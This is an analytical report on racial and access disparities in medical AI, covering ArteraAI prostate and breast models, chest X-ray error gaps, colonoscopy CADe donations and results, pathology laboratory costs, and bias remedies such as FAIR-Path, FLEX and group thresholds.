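The largest study comparing results by race, led by Mack Roach, used data from more than 5,000 men in randomised trials, nearly 1,000 of them Black. Roach said in an interview, *AI Predicts Prostate Cancer Prognosis Fairly Across Races* (Sava, 2025), that the model improved the prediction of outcomes, its scores had a similar distribution in both groups, and its effect did not appear to depend on race. Artera's *Journal of Clinical Oncology Publishes Significant Evidence in Advancing Racial Equity* summarises this as "no evidence of algorithmic bias".

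This is much stronger evidence than a comparison involving 72 patients, but it addresses a somewhat different question. A one-point increase in the score can raise risk by the same proportion in both groups even if patients in one group have twice the risk at every score. Ruling that out requires comparing predicted with observed risk in each group.

The trials also reduced differences in care, because men in the same trial arm received the same treatment. This helps isolate the model's contribution to any gap, but makes the result less informative about hospitals where Black and White patients receive different care. UroToday's *ASTRO 2025* (2025) notes that the model was developed from North American phase III trials, so the fairness study may not have been a fully independent test.

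Evidence from outside North America is thinner. In *An artificial intelligence–digital pathology algorithm to predict outcomes*, Webking, Trivedi and colleagues tested a model on 88 native African men, nearly all treated with radiotherapy. The model, which combines slides and clinical information, had a C-index of 0.86 for metastasis. The C-index is similar to AUROC but accounts for when events happen, and a value of 0.86 means the model ranked these men's risk well. Median follow-up was only 27 months, too short to check a ten-year risk, and the abstract reports no calibration.

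### ArteraAI Breast

ArteraAI Breast is for patients who have had surgery for early breast cancer of the most common type, which responds to hormones and lacks high levels of the HER2 protein. It combines slides with the patient's age, the tumour's size and whether cancer has reached the lymph nodes. A single cutoff divides patients into low and high risk of metastasis.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* reports that Artera trained the model on 8,549 patients from four trials. Only one of those trials recorded race, and 169 of its 2,485 patients were Black. Artera could not have checked calibration by race in most of its training data.

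The validation study followed 1,271 patients from three US sites, one of which supplied 81% of them. The ten-year risk of metastasis was 2.8% in the low group and 16.6% in the high group. By race, the results were:

| Group | Low: patients | Low: metastases | Low: ten-year risk (95% CI) | High: patients | High: metastases | High: ten-year risk (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 718 | 13 | 2.8% (1.6–5.1%) | 351 | 52 | 20.1% (15.3–26.3%) |
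| African American | 77 | 2 | 3.2% (0.8–12.3%) | 63 | 4 | 6.4% (2.4–16.1%) |

Here, African American and White patients labelled "low" had similar risks, but African American patients labelled "high" had about a third of the risk of White patients with the same label. The software also put 45% of African American patients in the high group, compared with 33% of White patients. If this pattern is real, the likely harm is overtreatment, such as chemotherapy for patients who would gain little from it.

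Differences in follow-up could have produced much of this gap. The high group's five-year risks were closer, at 6.4% for African American patients and 9.7% for White patients. Between years five and ten, 19 White patients in this group had a metastasis, but no African American patients did. About three African American patients would be expected to, given equal follow-up and equal risk. If few African American patients remained under observation after five years, their late metastases would be missing from the data. The summary doesn't give the length of follow-up by race.

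The FDA points out that, within each racial group, patients labelled high had a higher risk than the group overall, and those labelled low had a lower one. This shows only that the labels put patients in the right order within each group. A group's overall risk normally lies between the risks of its two categories, so almost any tool that ranks patients better than chance would produce this result, even if "high" meant a 6% risk in one group and a 20% risk in another.

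A label can also depend on which laboratory scans the sample. Artera had three laboratories each scan the same 50 samples five times, using the same model of Philips scanner. For 47 samples, the label was the same on all 15 scans. One sample near the cutoff was labeled low on every scan at one laboratory and high on every scan at another.

### Equal ranking, unequal errors

Whether a group difference comes from poor ranking or from shifted scores affects which remedy can work. Suppose, for example, that patients with a disease score 1.5 standard deviations higher on average than those without it, in both Group A and Group B. Every score in Group B is also half a standard deviation lower than the equivalent score in Group A. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC is 0.86 in both groups, but one threshold gives them different error rates:

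| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 80% | 63% |
| False alarms among patients without it | 26% | 12% |

Lotfinia and colleagues found racial gaps in chest X-ray models that fit this pattern. False alarm rates typically differed between racial groups by 12 per 100 clear X-rays at one hospital and 6 per 100 at the other, but AUROC did not differ significantly at either.

If scores are shifted, the group with the fewest false alarms should also have the most missed disease. At the first hospital, the same racial group had both the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 of 117 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two were unrelated. At the second, this happened in 48 models, compared with 39 expected. None of the racial gaps in sensitivity was statistically significant on its own at either hospital, so the evidence for extra false alarms is stronger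 than the evidence for extra missed disease.

The pattern did not hold for age. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models had a significant gap in AUROC between age groups, and adjusting a threshold would not be enough to fix those models.

Unequal error rates don't show that a model is miscalibrated. If a disease is less common in Group B, even a well-calibrated model will usually have different error rates in the two groups, and raising Group B's scores to equalise those rates would overstate its risk. If the disease is equally common in both groups, lower scores for Group B would mean that the model understates its risk. Lotfinia and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

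It is also unclear how far the finding applies to pathology. The study's own models analysed chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images. For skin and retinal images, no measure showed a significant gap by skin type, race or ethnicity, although some groups were small. The study's re-analysis of Vaidya and colleagues' pathology audit covered only sensitivity, which can't distinguish poor ranking of patients from a shift in their scores.

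The published data on ArteraAI Prostate include only six metastases in African American patients, two in each of the three categories. That is too few to judge either the score's ranking or its calibration in these patients. Lowering the cutoff for them would move some men from surveillance to surgery or radiotherapy, and two metastases are not enough evidence to justify that.

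## Which hospitals and patients get these tools?

AI for colonoscopy is fairly simple to install. According to Medtronic's *Health Equity Assistance Program Information Guide* (2022), a company representative connects a GI Genius unit to the existing video equipment, usually on a day when patients are booked, and stays to help with the first cases. The unit doesn't connect to the hospital's network. A pathology laboratory, by contrast, has to change how it handles its slides before it can run any AI.

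Access is therefore likely to be more unequal in pathology. But the most useful evidence from poorer hospitals is about colonoscopy, because Medtronic donated 133 CADe units in 2022 and at least three recipients later published results.

### What a laboratory must have

To read a glass slide, a pathologist needs a microscope. To run AI on it, the laboratory needs a good deal more, as *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* sets out:

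- a scanner fast enough for the workload, and staff to load it and repeat failed scans
- an image management system, the software that files, finds and displays the scans
- servers or cloud storage, and a network that can carry very large files
- a link to the laboratory information system, the database that records which specimen belongs to which patient
- software licences, maintenance, cybersecurity, training and technical support

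Digital pathology needs a lot of storage and network capacity. At three bytes per pixel, an uncompressed scan of 60,000 by 40,000 pixels takes up 7.2 gigabytes. If compression shrinks it fifteenfold, to about half a gigabyte, a laboratory that scans 50,000 slides a year needs about 24 terabytes of new storage every year. Sending 200 compressed scans to a cloud service would take nearly 11 hours on a 20-megabit-per-second connection.

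A laboratory that switches to digital pathology saves little because it still has to make the glass slides, whereas hospitals that switched to digital X-rays could stop buying film.

Validating AI tools also takes a lot of staff time. Bessen, Alexander and colleagues (2025) surveyed 63 US pathologists and laboratory managers in July 2024 for *Perspectives on Reducing Barriers to the Adoption of Digital and Computational Pathology*. The researchers work for a consultancy and for the drug company AstraZeneca. Respondents whose laboratories had adopted AI analysis reported that validating it took an average of five months and the equivalent of 4.4 full-time staff. That is about 22 months of one person's work, or 3,500 hours. A laboratory that runs the software on 200,000 slides in the first year would spend about one minute of validation time per slide, while one that runs it on 20,000 would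 spend more than ten.

Several pathologists in the survey said that they scanned slides but didn't store the images, because of cost and privacy. Bessen and colleagues suggest that a scanner and a routine for using it might be enough to run AI. But the FDA authorised Paige Prostate and Galen for a single Philips scanner model, so a small laboratory can't buy the cheapest scanner and expect to add either product.

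### How many laboratories are using AI?

Bessen and colleagues describe US adoption as low, but their survey can't provide a rate because they accepted only people who already had some familiarity with digital pathology. In later interviews, they also learned that some respondents had counted software they used only for research or validation.

AI was not routine even in this favourable sample. Three-quarters of the laboratories showed scans at tumour boards, the meetings where specialists discuss a patient's treatment, but fewer used automated scoring. In more than 75% of their answers, respondents said it would be somewhat to very challenging to provide AI analysis at a doctor's request.

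Laboratories without AI most often cited the lack of guideline recommendations as a reason for not adopting it, followed by algorithms whose workings they couldn't inspect, uncertain payment and inadequate clinical evidence. Those with experience of AI complained that different makers' systems didn't work together and that similar algorithms gave different answers. Some laboratories that could afford AI are probably choosing to wait, which weakens the assumption that the richest will always have it first.

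Funding seems to matter more where laboratories have only begun to digitise. In *Pathologists' user experience in the era of digital pathology*, a survey from one such region, 76.9% of respondents cited lack of funding as a barrier, and 72% were interested in digital pathology if money became available. Although 80.6% had adequate internet, only 64.1% had a laboratory information system and 63% had barcodes, so more than a third would need to improve their record-keeping before they could reliably match scans to patients. Judging by the percentages, the survey was probably small, perhaps with as few as 39 respondents.

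Specialist centres in rich countries can lack scanners too. According to *Digital neuropathology of neurodegenerative disorders*, some Alzheimer's disease research centres in the United States still had no scanner in 2025.

A laboratory without a scanner can send its slides elsewhere, as happened in the Iraqi prostate study. That was practical for a few hundred slides from patients whose diagnosis was already known. In routine care, patients would have to wait for the courier, and the two laboratories would have to coordinate their reports, which American pathologists also listed among the difficulties of sending work out.

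### Who pays, and who saves

US laboratories bill insurers for each service under a numbered code. Digital pathology has its own codes, and more were added in 2024, but Bessen and colleagues report little if any success in getting insurers to pay for them. Some codes are too new to have a fee, and the others bring in no more than the codes for ordinary microscope work. A laboratory that scans a slide therefore takes on an extra cost without earning more.

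A laboratory has to recover the cost of these tools through gains such as faster reading, easier consultation between hospitals or paid work on drug trials. A large academic laboratory has more of these opportunities than a community hospital. *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology* notes that smaller services may struggle to show an early return on the investment.

The incentives are different in colonoscopy. American doctors typically earn more when they remove a polyp than when they only look, and the pathology and any follow-up examination bring in further fees. A clinic paid per procedure can therefore recoup some of the cost of CADe, even if insurers pay nothing for the software.

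A health system with a fixed budget has to absorb those extra procedures, but it could also benefit if CADe prevents cancers. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Young, Edwards and Singh, 2023) cites a simulation in which using CADe across the United States prevented 7,194 cancers and 2,089 deaths a year and saved $290 million. These figures are projections, and any savings would come years later, to whoever was paying for the patient's care by then. A private clinic would not receive them, but the VA may well, because it often treats the same people for decades. This could be one reason it was willing to buy CADe for all its facilities.

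England's National Health Service pays for colonoscopies and for treating the cancers they fail to prevent, so it would save on treatment if CADe prevented more of them. But NICE was unsure that CADe is good value. It has temporarily permitted hospitals to use CADe but doesn't require them to buy it, so a patient's access will depend partly on local budgets.

### The donation programme

Medtronic launched its donation programme in February 2022 with support from Amazon Web Services, and the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) reviewed the applications. The first five recipients included large public hospitals in Chicago, Atlanta and Houston and a community hospital in the small town of Delta, Utah. Together, the five recipients performed an estimated 17,000 colonoscopies a year, according to ASGE's *Initial Recipients of Health Equity Program Announced* (2022).

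The partners planned to place 50 units but raised the number to 133, at 62 facilities, because so many hospitals applied (ASGE, *Health Equity Program Expanded to Accommodate Overwhelming Requests for GI Genius*). Medtronic (2022) said the recipients mainly served communities that had low screening rates or lacked access to the technology. At Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, which received the first units, about 80% of the gastroenterology patients were Black.

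ASGE's *Health Equity Assistance Program Recipients* also includes some large academic centres, among them hospitals of the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Many teaching hospitals in American cities treat large numbers of poor patients, so these units may still have gone to the right places. But the list doesn't include patients' income or insurance, so it can't show how well the programme reached those it was meant for.

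To receive the donation, a hospital needed one of five listed video processors, so a hospital with other equipment would have had to replace it first. The donation covered installation, support and software upgrades for three years. After that, the hospital had to pay for upgrades and support, or it could return the unit. For hospitals that joined in 2022, the free period ended in 2025. If the loss of skill reported from Poland is real, endoscopists at a hospital that gave up its units could have found fewer adenomas than before the donation. However, the Norwegian study found no such decline after removal.

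Medtronic planned to measure the programme's impact with an optional survey of the doctors. It didn't collect colonoscopy video or patient data, so it couldn't directly measure whether the units helped doctors find more adenomas. No report on outcomes across all 62 facilities appears to have been published, but three hospitals on the list published their own results.

### Results from three recipients

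All three studies measured the adenoma detection rate (ADR):

| | Riverside, California | Pullman, Washington | Harbor-UCLA, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Before and after | Before and after |
| Setting | County health system | Rural hospital | Urban safety-net hospital |
| Colonoscopies | 1,100 | 2,872 | 1,008 |
| ADR without CADe | 34.4% | 30.1% | 38.1% |
| ADR with CADe | 42.5% | 35.8% | 40.6% |
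| Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | +8.1 (2.4 to 13.8) | +5.6 (2.2 to 9.1) | +2.4 (−4.3 to 9.2) |

The intervals and the 40.6% for Harbor-UCLA are simple calculations from the published figures. The three intervals overlap a great deal, even though the results look different, and all are compatible with a gain of 5 points, about what the VA found.

The Riverside trial (NCT05963724) is the strongest of the three studies. It ran in Riverside County's public health system from September 2022 to March 2023. Hey SoCal's *RUHS study* reports that an ASGE grant funded the software. The registry entry, *Real-Time CAD for Colonic Neoplasia* (2023), lists the trial as completed and shows no results, but the researchers published them in 2024.

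In *The Efficacy of Real-time Computer-aided Detection of Colonic Neoplasia in Community Practice*, Thiruvengadam, Solaimani and colleagues report that 72.7% of the patients were Hispanic. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy rose from 0.60 to 0.89 with computer-aided detection. Most of the extra adenomas were smaller than 5 mm. The detection rate for sessile serrated lesions rose from 2.0% to 4.7%.

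The benefit of CADe seemed to fade during the trial. ADR was 47.2% with CADe and 33.7% without it in the first half, and 38.7% and 34.9% in the second. Endoscopists may have paid more attention to CADe's boxes when they were new. But the gain fell by just under 10 points, and if the two halves were equal in size, the margin of error for that change is about 11 points, so chance could explain it. According to the abstract, however, the early gain was significantly larger.

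The researchers registered the trial in July 2023, two months after it ended, so the entry can't show which outcomes they chose in advance. *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer Aided-Detected of Colonic Neoplasia in an Underserved Population* (2023), which reported interim results that May, listed both ADR and the detection of sessile serrated lesions as primary outcomes, but the final paper listed only ADR. This change doesn't affect the ADR result, but the serrated lesion result deserves more caution.

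Hey SoCal also reports a prediction of 12 fewer cancers and five fewer deaths in the group examined with AI. That can't apply to the trial's 550 or so CADe patients over the next ten years, because in the simulation the guideline panels used, only four or five people in a group that size would develop colorectal cancer in that time without CADe. The prediction presumably refers to a much larger group or a longer period.

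The small hospital in Pullman has no gastroenterologist. Two general surgeons and a family doctor perform its colonoscopies. Doctors without specialist training in gastroenterology do about half of all colonoscopies in the rural United States, according to Claassen, Johnston and colleagues (2025) in *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection on adenoma*.

With CADe, the group's ADR rose from well below the US minimum of 35% to just above it, but the gains were uneven. One surgeon's rate rose from 31.2% to 40.1% and the family doctor's from 30.4% to 37.2%, while the surgeon with the lowest starting rate improved only from 28.3% to 30.4%.

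The study had no comparison group and covered more than three years, so growing experience could explain part of the improvement. The doctors may also have started inspecting the bowel for longer. They averaged over 10 minutes with CADe, but the hospital had no earlier times to compare.

ADR rose less than half as much at Pullman as in an earlier trial, although Claassen and colleagues conclude that their gain was greater than in earlier research. They compared a relative increase with an increase in percentage points. ADR at Pullman rose by 18.7% in relative terms, or 5.6 percentage points, while the 14.4% they cite from the earlier trial was a gain in percentage points, as Medtronic's guide shows.

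Harbor-UCLA, a public hospital near Los Angeles, started using GI Genius in November 2022. *Long-term impact of artificial intelligence on colorectal adenoma detection in high-risk colonoscopy* (Chow, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compared 278 colonoscopies from the three months before with 730 from three periods over the following year. Two-thirds of the patients were Hispanic, about 11% were Black and 7% were non-Hispanic White. About two-thirds were insured only through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Most came because of symptoms or a positive stool test, since safety-net hospitals often screen with stool tests and reserve colonoscopy for people with a reason for concern.

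ADR was 38.1% before CADe, then 42.0%, 40.0% and 39.5% in the three later periods. None of the differences was statistically significant, and detection of advanced adenomas barely changed. Chow and colleagues conclude that CADe did not improve on high-quality colonoscopy in these patients. Endoscopists who had done more than 3,000 colonoscopies performed or supervised every examination, and they routinely checked the right side of the bowel twice, so there may have been less for the software to find. But the study was too small to rule out a gain as large as the 8 points seen in trials.

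### Does AI help most where specialists are scarce?

Young and colleagues argue that software that brings ordinary endoscopists up to an expert's standard would make care more equal, because not every patient can reach an expert. They quote a 2022 position paper from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, which describes this as AI's task, rather than further raising the detection rates of the best performers.

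Some trials support this view. A Hong Kong trial, presented alongside *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer Aided-Detected of Colonic Neoplasia in an Underserved Population*, included only trainees who had done fewer than 500 colonoscopies. Their ADR was 57.0% with CADe and 43.9% without, and those with fewer than 200 colonoscopies gained the most. In the Taiwanese trial, less experienced endoscopists caught up with their more experienced colleagues.

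Other studies found that CADe helped all endoscopists about equally or helped none of them. In the VA, even endoscopists with an ADR above 65% improved. At Stanford, CADe did not narrow the gap between the endoscopists who had found the most adenomas and those who had found the fewest. Young and colleagues themselves describe a study in which ADR rose from 19.9% to 26.4% overall but did not improve among the less experienced doctors. Their conclusion that CADe is "clearly meeting its objective" is too strong for such mixed results.

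A hospital with few specialists may also struggle with the extra work that CADe creates. When the Hong Kong trainees used CADe, they removed harmless tissue in 51.8% of patients, compared with 34.5% without it. A pathologist has to read a slide of every piece of removed tissue that the endoscopist doesn't discard, and a hospital short of gastroenterologists may be short of pathologists too.

In pathology, Paige's reader study gives the argument some support, since two of the generalists gained far more from the software than the specialists did. But hospitals that rely on generalists are often smaller ones, which are the least able to pay for scanners and months of validation, so they may be less likely to get the software even though it would help them most.

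Research has also concentrated on better-equipped places. Leggett, Plowman and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection multicenter international randomized controlled study*, point out that researchers have tested CADe mainly at academic centres rather than community practices. Even Pullman had modern high-resolution endoscopes, so its results may not apply to a rural hospital with old ones.

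### When the obstacle is getting a colonoscopy

CADe can help only people who have a colonoscopy, and many who need one don't get one. UCLA's *Multilevel Intervention to Improve Follow-up Colonoscopy Rates After Abnormal FIT Results* describes low rates of follow-up colonoscopy in safety-net clinics after a positive stool test. In US counties with fewer gastroenterologists per person, delays are longer, fewer people complete a colonoscopy and more die from colorectal cancer.

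As a result, software that works equally well for everyone can still widen a gap. Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two areas have a positive stool test, and that 800 in Area A but only 500 in Area B go on to have a colonoscopy. Endoscopists in both areas find adenomas in 50.0% of patients without CADe and 54.9% with it, the size of gain that the VA saw:

| Patients with an adenoma found | Area A | Area B | Gap |
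|---|---|---|---|
| No CADe in either area | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| CADe in both areas | 439 | 275 | 164 |
| CADe in Area A only | 439 | 250 | 189 |
| CADe in Area B only | 400 | 275 | 125 |

Giving CADe to both areas helps both but slightly widens the gap between them, because it reaches more people in Area A. The gap grows most if only Area A, the better-served area, buys CADe. Donating units only to Area B narrows the gap, which is the argument for a programme like Medtronic's, but most of the gap remains.

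Area B could get the same benefit without software by raising the number of people who have a colonoscopy from 500 to 550. That might be the better choice, because the extra adenomas that endoscopists find with CADe are mostly small, whereas the 50 additional people would include some with large adenomas or cancers that nobody would otherwise have found.

If Area B has no spare colonoscopy appointments, CADe could also take some away from people still waiting. In a pooled analysis of trials that Young and colleagues cite, the share of patients who needed more intensive follow-up under US guidelines rose from 8.4% to 11.3% with CADe. Among 500 patients in Area B, about 15 more would return early for another colonoscopy. If each took the place of someone who had never had one, endoscopists would miss the chance to find adenomas in about seven people. That would offset more than a quarter of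 the benefit from CADe, which had helped to find adenomas in 25 extra patients.

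## Which remedies reduce the gaps?

Developers and hospitals can try to fix software that works less well for some patients, though this won't help people who never get a colonoscopy. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2026) sorts the remedies into changing the training data, changing how the model learns, and adjusting its scores afterwards. The most striking result in pathology comes from changing how the model learns. Much of the evidence on the other remedies comes from chest X-rays.

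### Collecting more varied data

Adding training slides from under-represented patients should help if a model makes mistakes because it has seen too few such cases. It may do little if the cause is how a hospital stains its slides. Yu's team at Harvard found gaps even between groups that had contributed similar numbers of slides. Models also don't always perform best on the largest group. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models that write chest X-ray reports did worse for White patients, the largest group in the data.

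A good test would be to train the same model twice, on equally large image collections from different populations. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* reports such a test with retinal photographs. The researchers trained one model on 904,170 images from a London eye hospital and the other on the same number from a diabetes programme in Shanghai. They found performance gaps between age groups, but sex and ethnicity had little effect. Pathology slides might give a different result because, unlike retinal photographs, they are stained in a laboratory.

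More varied data also lets researchers measure a gap, which no training method can do. Public endoscopy collections are poorly suited to this. Queiroz and colleagues list three large ones, totaling about two million images. HyperKvasir, from Norway, and LDPolypVideo, from China, include no demographic information. SUN-SEG, from Japan, records age and sex but not race.

### Reweighting what is already there

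Developers who can't get more slides from a small group can give the existing ones more weight in training. If a training set has 900 patients from Group A and 100 from Group B, weighting each Group A patient at 0.56 and each Group B patient at 5 gives the two groups equal influence. Resampling does much the same by showing the model each Group B slide nine times as often as each Group A slide.

Neither method adds new tumours to the training data. If only four Group B patients have a rare subtype, the model trains on the same four more often and may memorise them.

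Remedies have reduced the gaps only modestly. In the Mass General Brigham audit, switching to features from a foundation model narrowed the gaps but did not close them, and reweighting helped less. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that resampling narrowed gaps in chest X-ray models only in some settings. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) compares reweighting with a penalty for unequal error rates, both applied to software that reconstructs medical images. The penalty reduced bias slightly more, with a median reduction of 16.5% for sex bias, but reweighting lowered performance less.

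Models can still distinguish between groups after the groups are balanced in training. When Chen and colleagues balanced racial categories this way, they could still predict race almost as well as before.

### FAIR-Path: changing what counts as similar

Yu's team developed FAIR-Path, which changes the training objective. It uses contrastive learning, a method that teaches a model which images should have similar features and which should not. According to Caruso, FAIR-Path makes the model emphasise differences between cancer types and play down differences between demographic groups.

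A simple version of supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to choose the comparisons, works like this:

1. The model turns each slide into a feature vector.
2. Training picks one slide and pairs it with a slide of the same cancer type from a patient in another demographic group. It pulls these two vectors together.
3. It pushes the first vector away from those of other cancer types, including slides from patients in the same demographic group.

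A standard formula for the penalty, or loss, is:

loss = −log [ exp(*s*⁺/τ) / (exp(*s*⁺/τ) + Σ exp(*s*⁻/τ)) ]

*s*⁺ is the similarity between the two slides that should match, each *s*⁻ is the similarity to a slide that should not match, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences.

Suppose the first slide shows a lung adenocarcinoma from a Black patient, the second an adenocarcinoma from a White patient, and the third a squamous cell cancer from another Black patient. At first, the model gives the first slide a similarity of 0.5 to the second and 0.7 to the third, perhaps because one hospital stained both Black patients' slides. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 2.13. If training changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.3, which requires the model to rely less on the stain and more on the cancer, the loss falls to 0.007.

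*Improving Fairness of Automated Chest X-ray Diagnosis by Contrastive Learning* (2024) describes a method that uses demographic labels to pair training images, but not as an input to the model. Developers therefore need to know the race, sex or age of the training patients, but a hospital could run the finished model without entering a new patient's race.

Caruso reports that FAIR-Path reduced diagnostic disparities by around 88%. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* gives the figure as "up to 88.5%". Neither defines it, and it could mean quite different things:

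- If it counts tasks, the share with a significant gap fell from 29.3% to about 3.4%. A task can leave that count even if its gap shrinks only slightly, from just above the limit of significance to just below it.
- If it measures the average size of the gaps, a 10-point gap would typically shrink to about 1.2 points.
- If "up to" is right, 88.5% is the best result and the typical one is smaller.

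Some of the reduction might also have happened without FAIR-Path. In some tasks, the gap was significant partly because chance made it look large, so ordinary retraining could shrink some of these gaps too. The proper comparison is with models retrained on the same slides without the new objective.

Caruso does not report results for hospitals that supplied no training slides, or whether overall accuracy changed. The chest X-ray study did include an external test. Its contrastive method raised AUROC in both the sex and age analyses, but the researchers report a smaller gap only for sex. They did not examine calibration, so the method could have equalised how well the model ranks patients in each group while making its risk estimates less reliable.

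### FLEX: using pathologists' knowledge

*FLEX* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model information about what the disease should look like instead of which patient groups to ignore. It uses features from foundation models trained on images paired with text, such as CONCH.

For each diagnosis, an attention mechanism selects typical tiles, the language model GPT-4o filters them, and pathologists check those that remain. Pathologists also approve short descriptions, such as "invasive ductal carcinoma". FLEX then compresses each tile's features and uses a contrastive loss to pull them towards the matching description. The description contains no information about the stain or scanner, so features that match it closely should contain less of that information too.

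The compression step is called an information bottleneck. In its standard form, training tries to maximise

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) − β *I*(*Z*; *X*)

where *X* is the original features, *Z* the compressed version, *Y* the diagnosis, and *I* the amount of information that two things share. The first term rewards the model for keeping what predicts the diagnosis. The second penalises it for keeping anything else, and a larger β makes it discard more.

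Huang and colleagues trained FLEX, a method for adapting pathology foundation models, on TCGA and tested it on two other collections, where it outperformed the comparison methods. The study covered 16 tasks and over 9,900 slides in total, according to the abstract reproduced in PolyU's *Prof. Emma Shujun WANG's research on "Knowledge-guided adaptation of pathology foundation models"* (2026). In a separate test that never split a TCGA hospital's slides between training and testing, FLEX raised accuracy at unseen hospitals by 15.13% in one task, classifying stomach cancers by how they grow.

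The researchers also report smaller gaps between racial groups, including between Black and White patients, in several tasks. Sensitivity differed less between groups than it did with stain normalisation. But the project's summary does not report the size of these gaps, so they cannot be compared with FAIR-Path's 88.5%.

As described here, FLEX does not require demographic labels for training, so a developer could apply it to a collection that omits race. Checking whether it had worked would still require those labels. FLEX seems best suited to gaps that arise because groups attend different hospitals. It might help less where the tumours themselves look different between groups, especially if most of the "typical" tiles come from one group.

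The fine-tuning methods described earlier also target differences between hospitals, and they can have a large effect. Filiot and colleagues clustered lymph node tiles by their Phikon-v2 features, then measured how well the clusters matched the tiles' hospitals and the presence of cancer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, fine-tuning reduced agreement with the hospitals from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised agreement with cancer from 0.00 to 0.67.

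The effect on accuracy varies by task. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports that all seven models got better at finding cancer in lymph node tiles, by up to 1.1 points, but worse at classifying breast tissue, by up to 2.4 points. A hospital choosing a breast cancer tool would want to know about that loss, even if average robustness had improved.

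### When one group just gets worse

A gap can close because the better-served group loses accuracy, which researchers call levelling down. Suppose that two groups each have 100 patients with cancer, and that a developer tries two remedies:

| | Found in Group A | Found in Group B | Gap | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 85 | 10 | 180 |
| First remedy | 86 | 86 | 0 | 172 |
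| Second remedy | 95 | 91 | 4 | 186 |

The first remedy reduces the gap by 100%, but mostly because nine fewer cancers are found in Group A, with only one more found in Group B. The second reduces the gap by 60%, with six more cancers found in Group B and no fewer in Group A. A percentage reduction in disparities, such as FAIR-Path's, doesn't show which of these happened, so readers need each group's results before and after the remedy.

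Bhosale and colleagues recognise this problem and use a score that divides average performance by (1 + gap). With the figures above written as fractions, the original model scores 0.90/1.10, or 0.82, the first remedy scores 0.86 and the second scores 0.89. The score doesn't fully solve the problem, because the first remedy still counts as an improvement although it misses eight more cancers.

Levelling down can be avoided. Yang and colleagues warn that forcing error rates to be equal often causes it, but several of their methods narrowed gaps in chest X-ray models with little or no loss of AUROC. However, among models that decide whether an X-ray is free of abnormalities, those with more equal error rates had less equal calibration and lower average precision.

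### Does fairness survive a move to another hospital?

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on X-rays from one Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the patient characteristic, the training method and its settings. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts the model missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Some corrective methods closed that gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

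The researchers then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC in Boston usually had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, the relationship was positive but weak.

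In one of their examples, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly cleared almost equal shares of ill men and ill women there. On the Boston X-rays, the rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points in women but only 0.8 in men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Developers can't test a model at every hospital in advance, so Yang and colleagues looked for a way to choose one using only the original data. Models whose features contained the least information about a patient's group tended to stay fairer at other hospitals than models chosen for having the smallest gap.

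Adversarial training, which removes this information, gave the fairest results on average. A second network tries to identify the patient's group from the features, and the main model learns to make it fail:

total loss = disease loss − λ × group loss

In the adversarial method, a larger λ puts more weight on hiding the group. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* applies an adversarial method to slides to hide which hospital they came from.

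The advantage may be small. Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, describes the adversarial models as only slightly fairer on new patients than those trained to do well on their worst-served group. The paper reports extremely small p-values, including 10⁻¹¹⁷ for one comparison, but it compared only 42 settings, too few to produce such a number. The researchers seem to have calculated it from 1,000 resamples of those settings, which would greatly overstate the certainty. Only two of the six collections recorded race, so racial fairness had just one outside test.

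Adversarial training can also backfire. Bhosale and colleagues found that it made their report-writing models lose clinical knowledge and perform worse overall.

FLEX is a partial test in pathology, because its accuracy held up better than that of other methods on outside slides. But the project's summary does not report racial gaps separately for training hospitals and new ones, and Yang and colleagues' results show why that comparison is needed.

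### Should each group have its own threshold?

Adjusting a threshold doesn't require retraining the model. In the earlier example of shifted scores, a single threshold detected 80% of disease in Group A and 63% in Group B. If a hospital lowered Group B's threshold by half a standard deviation, Group B's detection rate would also be 80%. Its false alarm rate would rise from 12% to 26%, the same as Group A's. Group A's results would not change.

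Supporters can point out that a shared threshold can itself produce unequal results. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a test that set one threshold to give a 20% false alarm rate across all patients. For fluid around the lungs, sensitivity minus the false alarm rate was about 11% worse in Black patients than the average across groups. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that a model can still pick up on race when race is left out of its inputs.

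One practical objection to group thresholds is that they require recorded race, which is often missing. Someone would also have to decide which threshold applies to a patient whose parents belong to different groups.

The moral objection is harder to answer. Two patients with identical scores could get different results because their forms have different boxes ticked, and one might have an operation that the other isn't offered.

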